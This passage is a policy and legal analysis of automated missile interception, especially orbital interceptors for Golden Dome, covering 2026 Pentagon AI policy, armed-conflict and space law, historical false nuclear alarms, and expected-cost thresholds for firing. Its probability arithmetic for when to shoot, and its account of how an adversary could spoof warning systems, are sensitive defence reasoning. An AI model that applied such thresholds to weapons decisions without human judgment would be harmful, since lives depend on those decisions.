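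Some evidence suggests that military AI projects fall short of related guidelines. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) described a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The auditors questioned one official on each of ten military AI projects, out of more than 300. Four said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system once it was in use. The office that teaches these principles had filled three of its ten posts. The sample was small, and some projects had barely started. But monitoring after deployment is also a condition for approving an autonomous weapon, and it could be the easiest condition to neglect for an interceptor that may wait years for its only battle.

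### What changed in 2026

The Pentagon moved towards more automation in 2026, but none of the changes it made public permits an orbital interceptor to fire by itself.

In April the Pentagon revised its doctrine on targeting, the guidance on how American forces choose what to attack. Officials did not announce the revision, and Bloomberg News revealed it in June in a report that NDTV carried as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. According to the doctrine, a human now starts each action, but in future there will be "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and the speed of war may require "completely autonomous systems". The same chapter warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for ethical guidelines, but does not supply them.

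A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". Phalanx does both in automatic mode, so the statement is true only if the official was not counting older software that follows fixed rules as AI. If so, the assurance would not cover a Golden Dome interceptor running conventional software either. The doctrine is a forecast in a manual mainly about planning strikes, and it does not replace the directive. But it shows that senior officers expect machines to start actions in attack as well as in defence.

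On June 5, President Trump ordered an update to the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defense secretary 90 days, until September 3, to issue it and required a review every year after that. The update must respect the chain of command and fit the memorandum's wider policy of adopting AI faster and removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The memorandum also requires AI to be reliable and controllable, and defines controllability as being able to monitor and correct a system. That describes a person on the loop and does not require anyone to approve each action.

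No updated directive seems to have been published. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth may have missed the deadline, or he may have issued the directive without releasing it, as happened with the targeting doctrine. The memorandum also called for a classified annex, so some of the new rules could stay secret. Until an update is published, the 2023 version is the best public guide to the policy.

Small changes to the rule's wording could determine whether an interceptor in orbit needs the senior review. It would no longer need that review if the Pentagon replaced "local defense" with "local or national defense" and added cities to the protected places. A definition of "local" could instead make clear that the review is required. With annual reviews of the rule, the wording could also change several times before the first orbital interceptor is ready.

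Senator Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth a week after the memorandum (Gallego, 2026). He asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the update shortened testing or left commanders less able to exercise judgment. His concern is reasonable for defence against ICBMs, because there have been few tests and no crew has combat experience to make up for that.

Others want the directive to cover more. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. The directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so a language model that summarised the situation for a crew, or turned an officer's priorities into numbers for the program that assigns interceptors, might never be reviewed. Under the CSIS proposal it probably would be, because it contributes to the decision to fire.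 The proposal would fit Golden Dome, where the command system on the ground may make that decision and the interceptor may only carry it out.

Hegseth also announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30, to build up the military's drones and robots under a four-star officer. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon planned to choose a commander by January 7 and have the command working in a basic form by October 1, 2027. She wrote that a new combatant command needs a statute. Lawyers at Greenberg Traurig read the law differently. In *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026), they wrote that the president can create the command himself but may need Congress to give it the budget and purchasing powers that Hegseth wants.

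The Senate's draft of the annual defence bill would authorise a similar command, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), but the two chambers were still negotiating in mid-November. By December, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* described congressional support as "tenuous". The command would mainly handle cheap uncrewed weapons, and nothing in the published plans moves the interception decision away from Northern Command.

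### Is an incoming missile a lawful target?

The law of armed conflict also applies to defence. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the 1977 treaty with the main modern rules on attacks, defines an attack as an act of violence against the adversary "in offence or in defence". Firing an interceptor is therefore legally an attack, and the crew must follow the rules for one. The United States never ratified the treaty but accepts many of its rules as custom that binds every country.

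Shooting down the missile itself is clearly lawful. Armed forces may attack an object if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it brings a definite military advantage. A nuclear missile on its way to a city meets that test by its nature, and nobody is aboard. The country under attack also has the right of self-defence under the United Nations Charter. No rule requires a person to approve the shot, but the law places its duties on people, so the commanders who set the machine's instructions remain responsible for what it attacks.

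One of those duties is to do everything feasible to check that the target is military. What is feasible depends partly on how much time there is, so a crew with 14 minutes has to check more than a system with 15 seconds. But a government that builds a weapon with no decision time is partly responsible for the lack of time. Its legal position would be stronger if it checked as much as possible beforehand, for example by recording announced space launches and studying what the rockets at each site normally carry.

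This duty is hard to reconcile with the earlier calculation of expected deaths, which favoured firing even if the chance of a real attack was only a few in 100,000. The Pentagon's law of war manual, as revised in July 2023, requires commanders to presume that an object is protected from attack unless the available information indicates that it is a military target. A chance of a few in 100,000 does not meet that standard. The law sets no percentage, but it requires evidence about the particular rocket, however high the stakes.

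In a crisis, the two approaches might agree. A rocket rising from a known missile silo during a war is far more likely to be a weapon than one rising from a commercial spaceport in peacetime. Rules of engagement that relied on the launch site and the state of relations would therefore have some legal basis, and much more than an order to shoot at every large rocket from a whole country.

Commanders must also cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military. They can do this after launch only if the interceptor can be stopped, so engineers have a legal as well as a practical reason to build in a way of stopping it.

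### Debris and people below

An attack is unlawful if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage. This includes harm from falling debris. In March 2018, fragments killed a man in Riyadh when Saudi Arabia's air defences engaged missiles from Yemen. Even so, few lawyers would have advised Saudi Arabia against trying to intercept the missiles.

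This problem is more serious in the boost phase, because a hit can leave the nuclear warhead intact to fall short on people who were never its target. The rule protects civilians of every nationality, so Canadians and Chinese count as much as Americans. It fits this case awkwardly because it weighs civilian harm against military advantage, and the main benefit of stopping the warhead is that other civilians survive. Most commanders would consider the shot justified, since the warhead might fall in the sea or fail to explode, while letting it strike its intended city would certainly kill a great many people.

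Besides deciding whether to fire, the defender must choose methods that keep civilian harm as low as feasible. If two moments for the interception offer an equal chance of success and one would drop the warhead in the Arctic Ocean, the defender should choose that one. The software would need a map of the population under the missile's path and a rule for using it. With so few seconds available, a hit may often be possible at only one moment, in which case this duty would not change the defender's choice.

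Software cannot make the legal judgment about what harm is excessive, but officials can make it beforehand by approving fire within certain limits and checking the likely results in simulations. Lawyers already accept something similar when a captain switches a ship's gun to automatic, but intercepting a strategic missile carries the added risk of a nuclear warhead falling on a neutral country.

Lawyers should raise these problems before the weapon exists. Additional Protocol I requires its members to examine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States has its own policy of legal reviews, which Directive 3000.09 applies to buying and modifying autonomous weapons. An interceptor that strikes a single object in space is not indiscriminate by design, so it should pass. Lawyers would need to examine its instructions for choosing targets more closely,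 and might have to repeat the review when engineers retrain the software that separates warheads from decoys.

Rushing these checks could weaken them. In September 2026 Hegseth ordered lawyers to finish reviews of counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. His order does not cover missile defence. Ten days may be enough to review a jammer that closely resembles the previous model, but not an orbital weapon with new rules about which rockets it may destroy.

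### What space law allows in orbit

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from placing nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, but it does not ban conventional weapons there. The treaty permits Golden Dome's planned interceptors because they would destroy a missile by colliding with it. Putting nuclear-armed interceptors in orbit, like the ones the Safeguard system based on the ground, would violate the treaty.

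The treaty's binding rule on peaceful use covers the Moon and other celestial bodies, where it forbids military bases and weapons tests. The rule does not cover orbits around the Earth, although people sometimes say that the treaty reserves space for peaceful purposes. The treaty also does not ban ICBMs, because lawyers generally agree that a warhead that crosses space for twenty minutes has not been placed in orbit.

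In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to develop, test or deploy space-based missile defences, including orbital interceptors. That ban was the main legal obstacle to the weapon in Michael's scenario. The United States withdrew in 2002, more than twenty years before Michael described the scenario, and nothing has replaced the treaty.

Countries must still act in space with due regard for the interests of others, and consult them before starting an activity that might harmfully interfere with theirs. Thousands of armed satellites would pass over every spaceport in the world, so other governments could reasonably ask how the software distinguishes their rockets from missiles.

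A 1972 convention also makes a country liable for damage done by its space objects. The country must pay for damage on the ground even if it did nothing wrong, but for damage to another country's spacecraft only if it was at fault. After a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor scattered debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about six million Canadian dollars and received three million. Canada would have a similar claim if pieces of an American interceptor fell on a Canadian town, though lawyers disagree about how far the convention applies in wartime. It is less clear who would pay if the enemy's warhead landed there after an American interceptor hit it.

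The liability rules would matter most after a mistake in peacetime. If the system destroyed a Chinese rocket carrying a weather satellite, China could claim that the United States was at fault and had also used force illegally. The United States could say it had honestly believed it was under attack, but that would probably not be a full defence. After mistakenly shooting down Iran Air flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, the United States agreed in 1996 to pay 61.8 million dollars to the victims' families, without admitting liability.

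### The Red Cross and the talks at the United Nations

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes respect for the laws of war, proposed new rules on autonomous weapons in 2021. It wants governments to ban those that target people and those whose effects nobody can predict well enough. It would allow others, but they should attack only objects that are military by nature, for a limited time and in a limited area. Civilians should be absent, and a person should be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off.

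A missile is military by nature, so the Red Cross proposal could allow machines that shoot missiles down. A Phalanx gun that a captain turns on during an attack at sea meets the proposal's other limits fairly well. An interceptor in orbit meets them less well because it might stay active for years and cover launch sites around the world, and some of the rockets within its reach would be civilian. Officials could bring it closer to those limits by switching it on only in a crisis and only over certain missile fields, but they would then lose their defence against a surprise attack.

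The ban on unpredictable weapons could also affect the choice of software. Engineers can predict how a program with fixed rules will respond to given measurements. A trained classifier is harder to predict when it faces decoys that weren't in its training data, and a language model choosing targets would be harder still. The Red Cross would therefore have much stronger grounds to object if Claude fired the interceptor than if conventional software did.

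Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Many favour banning autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law of armed conflict and limiting the rest, an approach like that of the Red Cross. Delegates often cite missile defences as autonomous weapons that already comply. But they have argued over whether the word "lethal" in the title of the talks excludes weapons aimed at objects. If so, most missile defences would be exempt from any new rules. Otherwise, the limits would apply to them, and governments would have to decide how much supervision is enough for a weapon that acts in seconds.

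The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that a growing number of countries and campaign groups want autonomous weapons regulated or banned. The United Nations had hoped for a binding treaty by 2026. In July 2026, Just Security judged that the talks had made modest progress but missed their main goals, partly because governments still disagreed about what an autonomous weapon is.

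The experts' group was due to report to the convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026. Members decide by consensus there, so any of them, including the United States and Russia, can block a text. Any new protocol would bind only the countries that accept it. A country that wanted interceptors in orbit could therefore decline to accept it, and its own policy would remain the most detailed limit on when they may fire.

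## What happens if the warning is false?

A false warning could make an automated defence destroy a harmless rocket, waste its interceptors, or launch something that a rival mistakes for an attack. Warning systems have wrongly reported nuclear attacks several times. In the four best-documented cases, people recognised the mistake within minutes, but an interceptor in orbit would have to fire within seconds.

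### Errors inside NORAD's computers

On November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD falsely showed a mass Soviet attack. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a National Security Archive guide to declassified documents, explains that software simulating an attack to test NORAD's computers had somehow got into the live warning display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce exactly how this happened. Newspapers wrongly reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake, and many accounts still repeat this.

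Defense Secretary Harold Brown reported to President Carter that the display showed more than 200 missiles on their way from submarines. A White House aide forwarded his report under the title *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979). A later National Security Archive publication puts the total at 1,400. The Pentagon and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, received data directly from the satellites and some radars as well as NORAD's analysis. Within a minute, officers there noticed that these sensors were working normally and had detected nothing.

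Brown wrote that a telephone conference had judged the attack false less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, from when the test data appeared to NORAD's assessment. By then, ten fighters had taken off, as had the plane from which a president would command a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard.

Brown told Carter that new rules for connecting the test computer had eliminated the risk of a repeat. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) records that test data passed as real on two successive days in March 1980. On the first day, a computer at a new radar site treated a simulated target as real, and on the second, an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position. Generals were supervising both tests, and officers recognised the errors at once. NORAD had asked for a separate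 test computer before the November alarm, but the request failed for lack of funds. It eventually got a separate test centre, which cost $16 million according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981).

The next serious alarm began at about 2:25 a.m. on June 3, 1980. A screen at SAC showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. SAC called NORAD, which had no sign of any launch, according to Hart and Goldwater's (1980) report to the Senate, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. A SAC officer still ordered the bomber crews to start their engines. The screen cleared, then showed 2,020 ICBMs. The Pentagon's screen later showed 220 ICBMs as having already landed.

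Officers had good reasons to disbelieve all this. The satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers didn't follow the pattern of a real attack, and the command posts' screens didn't match. Hart and Goldwater reported that every command post concluded within minutes that the warning was false. Yet the alert lasted 33 minutes, according to *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), a reconstruction by the nuclear weapons researcher Pavel Podvig. Nine minutes after NORAD had judged the data false, a Pentagon officer brought senior commanders into the conference, partly to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. Under the checklist for that step, a command aircraft took off over the Pacific.

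Investigators blamed a 46-cent chip. To check that its lines were open, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message in the format of an attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip changed some of the zeros to twos. The same thing happened on June 6, while engineers were trying to reproduce the fault, and SAC again sent its crews to start their engines. NORAD then changed the format of the test message. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's report with the sensors' own data before alerting the bombers.

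### Errors about what was in the sky

NORAD's sensors had been accurate throughout those alarms, but a Soviet sensor was wrong on September 26, 1983. Satellites reported one American missile and then four more (Sweeney, 2022, *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*). Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in the bunker that received the reports. The Soviet military had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier (National Park Service, *Stanislav Petrov*), so relations with the United States were tense.

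Petrov's training had taught him to expect hundreds of missiles in an American first strike, not five. He also had reason to distrust the satellites. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), they had entered service in late 1982 before they were fully ready, and he spent most of his working time fine-tuning their software. Physics Today reports that ground radar showed nothing unusual, but this was weaker evidence than it sounds, because the radars could not have seen the missiles until several minutes later.

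By his own later accounts, Petrov reported a false alarm within about five minutes, then had to wait to find out whether he was right. The usual explanation is that the satellites mistook sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket plumes. Soviet forces planned mainly to absorb an attack and retaliate afterwards, so a warning from his bunker would probably not have triggered a launch by itself. The popular story that he alone prevented a nuclear war therefore overstates his role.

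On January 25, 1995, Russian radar operators detected a real rocket. It had four stages, was rising off the coast of Norway, and resembled an American Trident II submarine missile in altitude and range, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022). It was carrying instruments to study the northern lights. EUCOM, the American military command for Europe, gives its peak altitude as 1,453 km. Norway had announced the launch a month earlier, but Smithsonian magazine reports that the notice never reached the radar technicians.

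Russian commanders thought that one missile might be the start of a larger attack. The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, and his nuclear briefcase was activated. Radar crews kept tracking the rocket until they could see that it was flying away from Russia, which accounts usually put at about eight minutes after launch. A former CIA official called this the most dangerous moment of the missile age, though Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) questions whether it was.

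### How much one alarm tells you

NORAD's officers held 1,544 routine conferences in 1979 about such things as heat sources that resembled a rocket, and 78 more about detections that might threaten North America, according to Hart and Goldwater. From the start of 1979 to the middle of 1980, only four alarms reached the level at which senior commanders joined the call, and none of the four was an attack.

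An example with invented numbers shows why an alarm is so likely to be false. Suppose that an attack comes on one day in a million, and that a sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks but raises a false alarm on one day in a thousand. Over a million days, or about 2,700 years, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms and, on average, 0.99 real ones:

P(attack | alarm) = (0.000001 × 0.99) / (0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.999999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.1%

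The sensor is very good, but attacks are so rare that an alarm means a real one only about once in a thousand times.

A second sensor with the same rates, whose errors are independent of the first's, would confirm 99 per cent of the real alarms but only about one in a thousand of the false ones. Over the million days, both sensors would together report on average about one false attack and 0.98 real ones, so a double alarm would be real about half the time. With a third such sensor, an alarm from all three would be real 99.9 per cent of the time.

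The result also depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm. If a crisis raised the chance of an attack to one day in a thousand, a single alarm would be correct about half the time. Officers are right to take the same signal more seriously in a crisis, which is also when a false alarm could do the most harm.

### When two sensors share a mistake

The second sensor helps this much only if its errors are independent. Suppose that some false alarms have a common cause and always affect both sensors:

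| Share of false alarms common to both sensors | False double alarms in a million days | Chance that a double alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% |
| 1% | 11 | 8% |
| 10% | 101 | 1% |
| All | 1,000 | 0.1% |

A second sensor loses most of its benefit if even one false alarm in a hundred has a cause common to both sensors, and it adds nothing if they share every error.

NORAD's alarms were a simple case of this. On June 3, 1980, screens in Nebraska and at the Pentagon showed an attack, but the messages on them had passed through the same faulty equipment, so they were not two independent warnings. Direct data from the satellites and radars provided the independent check.

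AI could create common causes of error that are harder to notice. If engineers train the software for a satellite and a radar on the same simulated attacks, both programs may learn the same incorrect pattern of missile behavior. An unusual research rocket could then trigger false warnings from both, even though one sensor measures heat and the other measures reflected radio waves. The same can happen when one program combines all the sensor data before anyone sees it. The alert tool that the Defense Innovation Unit requested in September 2026 would do this. Its confidence score might look like agreement among several sources when it reflects a single mistake in the program.

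### When is it worth acting?

How sure a commander should be depends on what a mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that the attack is real, B the benefit of acting if it is, and C the cost of acting if it isn't. Acting is better than doing nothing when the expected benefit is greater than the expected cost:

p × B > (1 − p) × C

which rearranges to:

p > C / (C + B)

The earlier calculation applied this rule to a mistaken shot that would kill ten people and a warhead that would kill 500,000, which gave a threshold of 0.002 per cent. In the example above, a single alarm means a 0.1 per cent chance that the warhead is real, which would be enough to justify firing.

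Unlike interception, retaliation could do far more harm if the warning is false than it would prevent if the warning is true. Launching nuclear missiles at a country that hasn't attacked could start a war that killed 100 million people. If the country has attacked, launching would not stop the warheads already in flight. Submarines and other surviving forces could still retaliate after those warheads land, so the main benefit of launching earlier is destroying enemy weapons that have not yet been fired. If that saved a million lives, the probability that the warning is true would have to exceed 100 / (100 + 1), or 99 per cent, to justify launching. Even two independent sensors would fall far short of that threshold.

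Odom made a similar argument in 1979, the year he forwarded Brown's report. According to the National Security Archive (2019), he opposed launching missiles rapidly on an electronic warning because the warning systems were "just not good enough" and because the American missiles would strike "empty Soviet silos". The first reason lowers p and the second lowers B.

The rule compares acting now with not acting at all, so it overstates the case for firing when waiting is possible. A crew with 14 minutes to fire at a warhead in midcourse can use some of that time to check whether radar confirms the satellite detection. An interceptor in orbit can't wait for confirmation, so the size of C matters much more.

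### Is an automatic shot in space low risk?

Michael told All-In that the risk was low because the target is in space and "you're just trying to hit something that's trying to get you". He called the approach "a safe way to take it out" when speaking to Pirate Wires. Both remarks assume that the warning is true. If it is false, the interceptor's target is something other than an attacking missile.

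He is partly right. An interceptor that strikes in space cannot hit an airliner, and a miss does much less harm than a mistaken nuclear launch. Some false alarms would also be harmless to an automated defence. In 1980, a faulty chip changed only the number of missiles in a message and supplied no tracks, so fire-control software would have had nothing to aim at.

A simulated attack like the one in 1979 could be worse if the software accepted some of its tracks as real. If the system fired four interceptors at each missile, it would use up all 44 in Alaska and California on 11 imaginary targets, and the 1979 display showed more than 200. Replacing them would take years, and until then the country would have no defence against a real ICBM. An orbital fleet would lose fewer interceptors to any one false alarm because only a few satellites are within reach of a launch site at a time, but each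 one used would leave a gap in coverage.

The 1995 alarm would probably have been the most dangerous for an interceptor in orbit. The rocket was real, had a hot plume and resembled a weapon. Establishing where it was going took about eight minutes, but the interceptor would have had to fire within a minute or two. The radars that provide an independent check would have detected most launches too late to help. According to Hart and Goldwater, satellites detect an ICBM shortly after launch, and the big northern radars detect it several minutes later. A boost-phase defence would therefore have to rely mostly on infrared satellites, the kind of sensor that failed in 1983. Several satellites looking from different angles would make a reflection from clouds easier to reject, but they would not show what a real rocket was carrying.

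If the rocket was carrying astronauts, they could die. If it was carrying a satellite, its owner would lose equipment that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Because the rocket had not yet reached orbital speed, most of the debris would fall back to Earth within the hour, and some could land on people.

Hitting something already in orbit could do more lasting damage. On October 3, 1979, a radar in Oregon mistook an old rocket body in a low, decaying orbit for a submarine's missile. Odom took the call, which he described as "chilling", and wondered "how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*. An interceptor fired at that object would have destroyed junk that was about to fall anyway, but debris from a satellite in a higher orbit can stay up for years. When China destroyed one of its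 own satellites at about 860 km in 2007, the collision produced more than 3,000 fragments large enough to track, and many are still in orbit.

The most serious danger is that a rival might mistake the interceptor for an attack. Ground-based interceptors launched from Alaska to meet a North Korean missile would be multi-stage rockets flying towards the Russian Far East. Russia knows where their silos are, which should help its officers identify them, but in 1995 it mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible attack even though it knew that Norway launched such rockets. An American orbital interceptor fired at a rocket over China would accelerate towards Chinese territory.

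Rivals notice American false alarms. After the November 1979 false alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Journalists later asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see an American alert on their own screens and respond, setting off a chain reaction. An official could only say he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones. The United States had not fired a missile or interceptor, and an actual launch would give a rival much more reason for alarm.

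Even a small chance of this changes the earlier calculation. In these invented cases, the war would kill 100 million people:

| Decision | C, expected deaths if the warning is false | B, lives saved if it is true | Act when the chance of attack exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept, no chance of starting a war | 10 | 500,000 | 0.002% |
| Intercept, one chance in 10,000 of starting a war | 10,000 | 500,000 | 2% |
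| Intercept, one chance in 1,000 of starting a war | 100,000 | 500,000 | 17% |
| Retaliate before the warheads land | 100 million | 1 million | 99% |

If firing an interceptor had a one in 10,000 chance of starting a war, a single alarm at 0.1 per cent would no longer justify firing, but a double alarm from independent sensors still would. Nobody knows the true chance. It would be close to zero for an interceptor fired over the Pacific in a quiet year, and much higher for one fired at a Chinese rocket during a war over Taiwan. Michael's claim is reasonable for some interceptions, but he applied it to the boost phase, when there is the least evidence and the interception happens near the rival's territory.

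### An enemy who wants the defence to fire

So far the false alarms have been accidents, but an adversary could also cause them on purpose, and not only to use up interceptors. If it launched a harmless, missile-like rocket every 30 days, the false-alarm rate in the example would rise about 34-fold, and only 0.003 per cent of alarms would be real attacks. The defender could keep firing and destroy a harmless rocket every month, or it could learn to ignore that kind of launch and then miss the real attack.

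The adversary would gain either way. Each engagement would also show the adversary what the software classifies as a missile and how quickly it responds. If an American weapon destroyed a research rocket on camera, other governments would probably blame the United States.

False data could serve the same purpose without a rocket. Hart and Goldwater asked whether officers who coped well with the errors of June 1980 could have handled a real attack that followed "stray and erroneous data introduced into the system". Podvig points out that introducing such data would now be called a cyberattack. He also sees a danger in training officers to expect one, because an officer who suspects an enemy behind every odd reading may find it harder to dismiss a simple malfunction.

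### Would AI make false alarms rarer?

AI could probably recognize the common kinds of false warning. A classifier could be trained on thousands of harmless events that people have already identified, including sunlight on clouds. Software could also apply the checks that officers made by hand in 1980, such as noticing that the numbers jumped from two to 200 to 2,020 and that the screens disagreed, which doesn't look like an attack.

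A language model could have helped in 1995 by matching Norway's launch notice to the rocket on the radar. Such notices are written in several languages and can easily get stuck in the wrong office. A model could search them in seconds and show the operator the original. An enemy could send a false notice, so a match alone should not cancel an alarm.

The benefit could be large. In the earlier example, cutting each sensor's false alarms to a tenth would raise the chance that a single alarm is real from 0.1 to 1 per cent. If two independent sensors both raised an alarm, the chance that it is real would rise from about 50 to 99 per cent.

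The serious false alarms came from failures that engineers had not prepared for, such as test data in a live display or a faulty chip that wrote twos in place of zeros. Fixing one cause did not prevent false alarms from others. GAO found in 1985 that NORAD had addressed the known problems, yet "the false events have not stopped". An AI classifier is least reliable on events unlike its training data, and it can assign high confidence to a wrong answer.

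Both effects can occur together. Suppose AI cuts each sensor's false alarms to a tenth, but the two sensors now share software, so a tenth of the remaining errors affect both. A double alarm would be real only about 9 per cent of the time, compared with half for the older sensors, whose errors were independent. Operators would see far fewer false alarms and might conclude that the system had become more trustworthy, even though agreement between its sensors had become much weaker evidence of an attack.

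Podvig argues that having a human in the loop is not a dependable safeguard either, because the operators of 1980 gave a lot of weight to a screen of random numbers even though the sensor data contradicted it. He asks what they would have done with a screen produced by a sophisticated AI. A call to NORAD might not have settled the matter if nobody there knew how the software had reached its assessment. The Patriot crews who shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 had a similar problem with much simpler software.

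Petrov's reasoning would be hard to apply to Golden Dome. He doubted the alarm because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. That is a sensible rule for judging a warning of a superpower's first strike, but the first version of Golden Dome is meant to stop a small attack by a country such as North Korea, which might involve one missile or five. An operator or program that dismissed small attacks as errors would ignore the kind of attack the system is meant to stop.

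The best protection is probably to do what worked in 1979 and 1980 and give officers at least one stream of sensor data that doesn't pass through the shared software. AI could filter the rest. This would cost little compared with an interceptor fleet, but officers would need training in reading the raw data and enough time to look at it. Midcourse crews would have that time, but an automated interceptor in orbit would have to fire before anyone could compare the raw data with the software's output.

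## Must a human decide on nuclear use, and does that rule cover interception?

American policy requires a human to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. None of the published commitments clearly extends that rule to an interceptor without a nuclear warhead, so the United States could let software fire one without breaking them. But the president might have to decide whether to retaliate in the same half hour, relying partly on information from the defence's software.

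### What governments have promised

The broadest wording is in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), which France, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted to a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 2022. The three governments promised to keep "human control and involvement" in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on using nuclear weapons. The U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), released that October, commits the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for every action critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

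China joined a narrower statement on November 16, 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Dawn reported that an official Chinese summary also included this point.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the two countries had never made this statement before. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), he told reporters he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons over to AI, and described the principle as a place to start. He had no assurance that the Trump administration would act on it.

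Congress wrote its own version into the defence authorization act for fiscal 2025, which became law in December 2024. According to the text in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, it is American policy that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", including the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". A positive action is something a person does, such as turning a launch key. A system that launched a missile unless someone stopped it would not meet that standard, so the law seems to rule out human-on-the-loop control of a nuclear launch. But the section uses "should" rather than "must", and it contains no penalty.

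The Pentagon last stated the policy publicly in February 2026, when a senior official described it to the Washington Post during the dispute with Anthropic.

| Commitment | Date | What a human must do | Mentions "informing" the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint paper by France, the United Kingdom and the United States | July 2022 | Control and take part in all critical actions | Yes |
| Nuclear Posture Review | October 2022 | Be in the loop for all critical actions | Yes |
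| Biden–Xi statement | November 2024 | Control the decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| Defence authorization act, section 1638 | December 2024 | Act to carry out the president's decision | No |
| Pentagon official's statement | February 2026 | Be in the loop on decisions whether to use nuclear weapons | No |

A stricter rule is probably no longer in force. In October 2024 the Biden administration issued a memorandum on AI and national security, NSM-25, with a framework that barred agencies from using AI to remove the human from actions critical to informing and executing the president's nuclear decisions. The White House memorandum of June 2026 rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which presumably includes the framework. The 2026 memorandum's public text doesn't mention nuclear weapons. Its classified annex may restore the ban, and the 2024 law still applies either way.

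Congress has considered going further. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) lists five notable AI provisions in the fiscal 2026 defense authorization act, none of which sets a rule for nuclear use. For fiscal 2027, the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed banning AI from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). The committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal, made in a separate bill, to ban using AI to target nuclear weapons. The House committee's version was less specific and deferred more to the Pentagon. The future of the whole act was still uncertain in mid-November, according to *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (Legal 500, 2026).

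### The vote at the United Nations

Most countries want a broader rule than the nuclear powers will accept. On December 1, 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, which demands "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. This was the Assembly's first attempt to deal with the subject, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

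The United Nations recorded 118 votes for the resolution, nine against and 44 abstentions. Six of the nine opponents have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, Israel and North Korea. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, report that every nuclear weapons state either opposed the resolution or abstained. That means China abstained, as did India and Pakistan if "nuclear weapons state" includes countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

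The United States, the United Kingdom and France voted against the resolution even though it is close to their own promise of 2022. The resolution covers whole systems, whereas the 2022 paper covers only critical actions, and each government can decide which actions those are. A government can also support a principle without wanting the Assembly to supervise it. When the American delegation opposed a related resolution on military AI, it complained of a "global governance regime" for AI.

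Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding. The members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty haven't agreed on a rule either. Their latest review conference ended in May 2026 without consensus (Jiji Press, *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution*, 2026).

### What "informing" would cover

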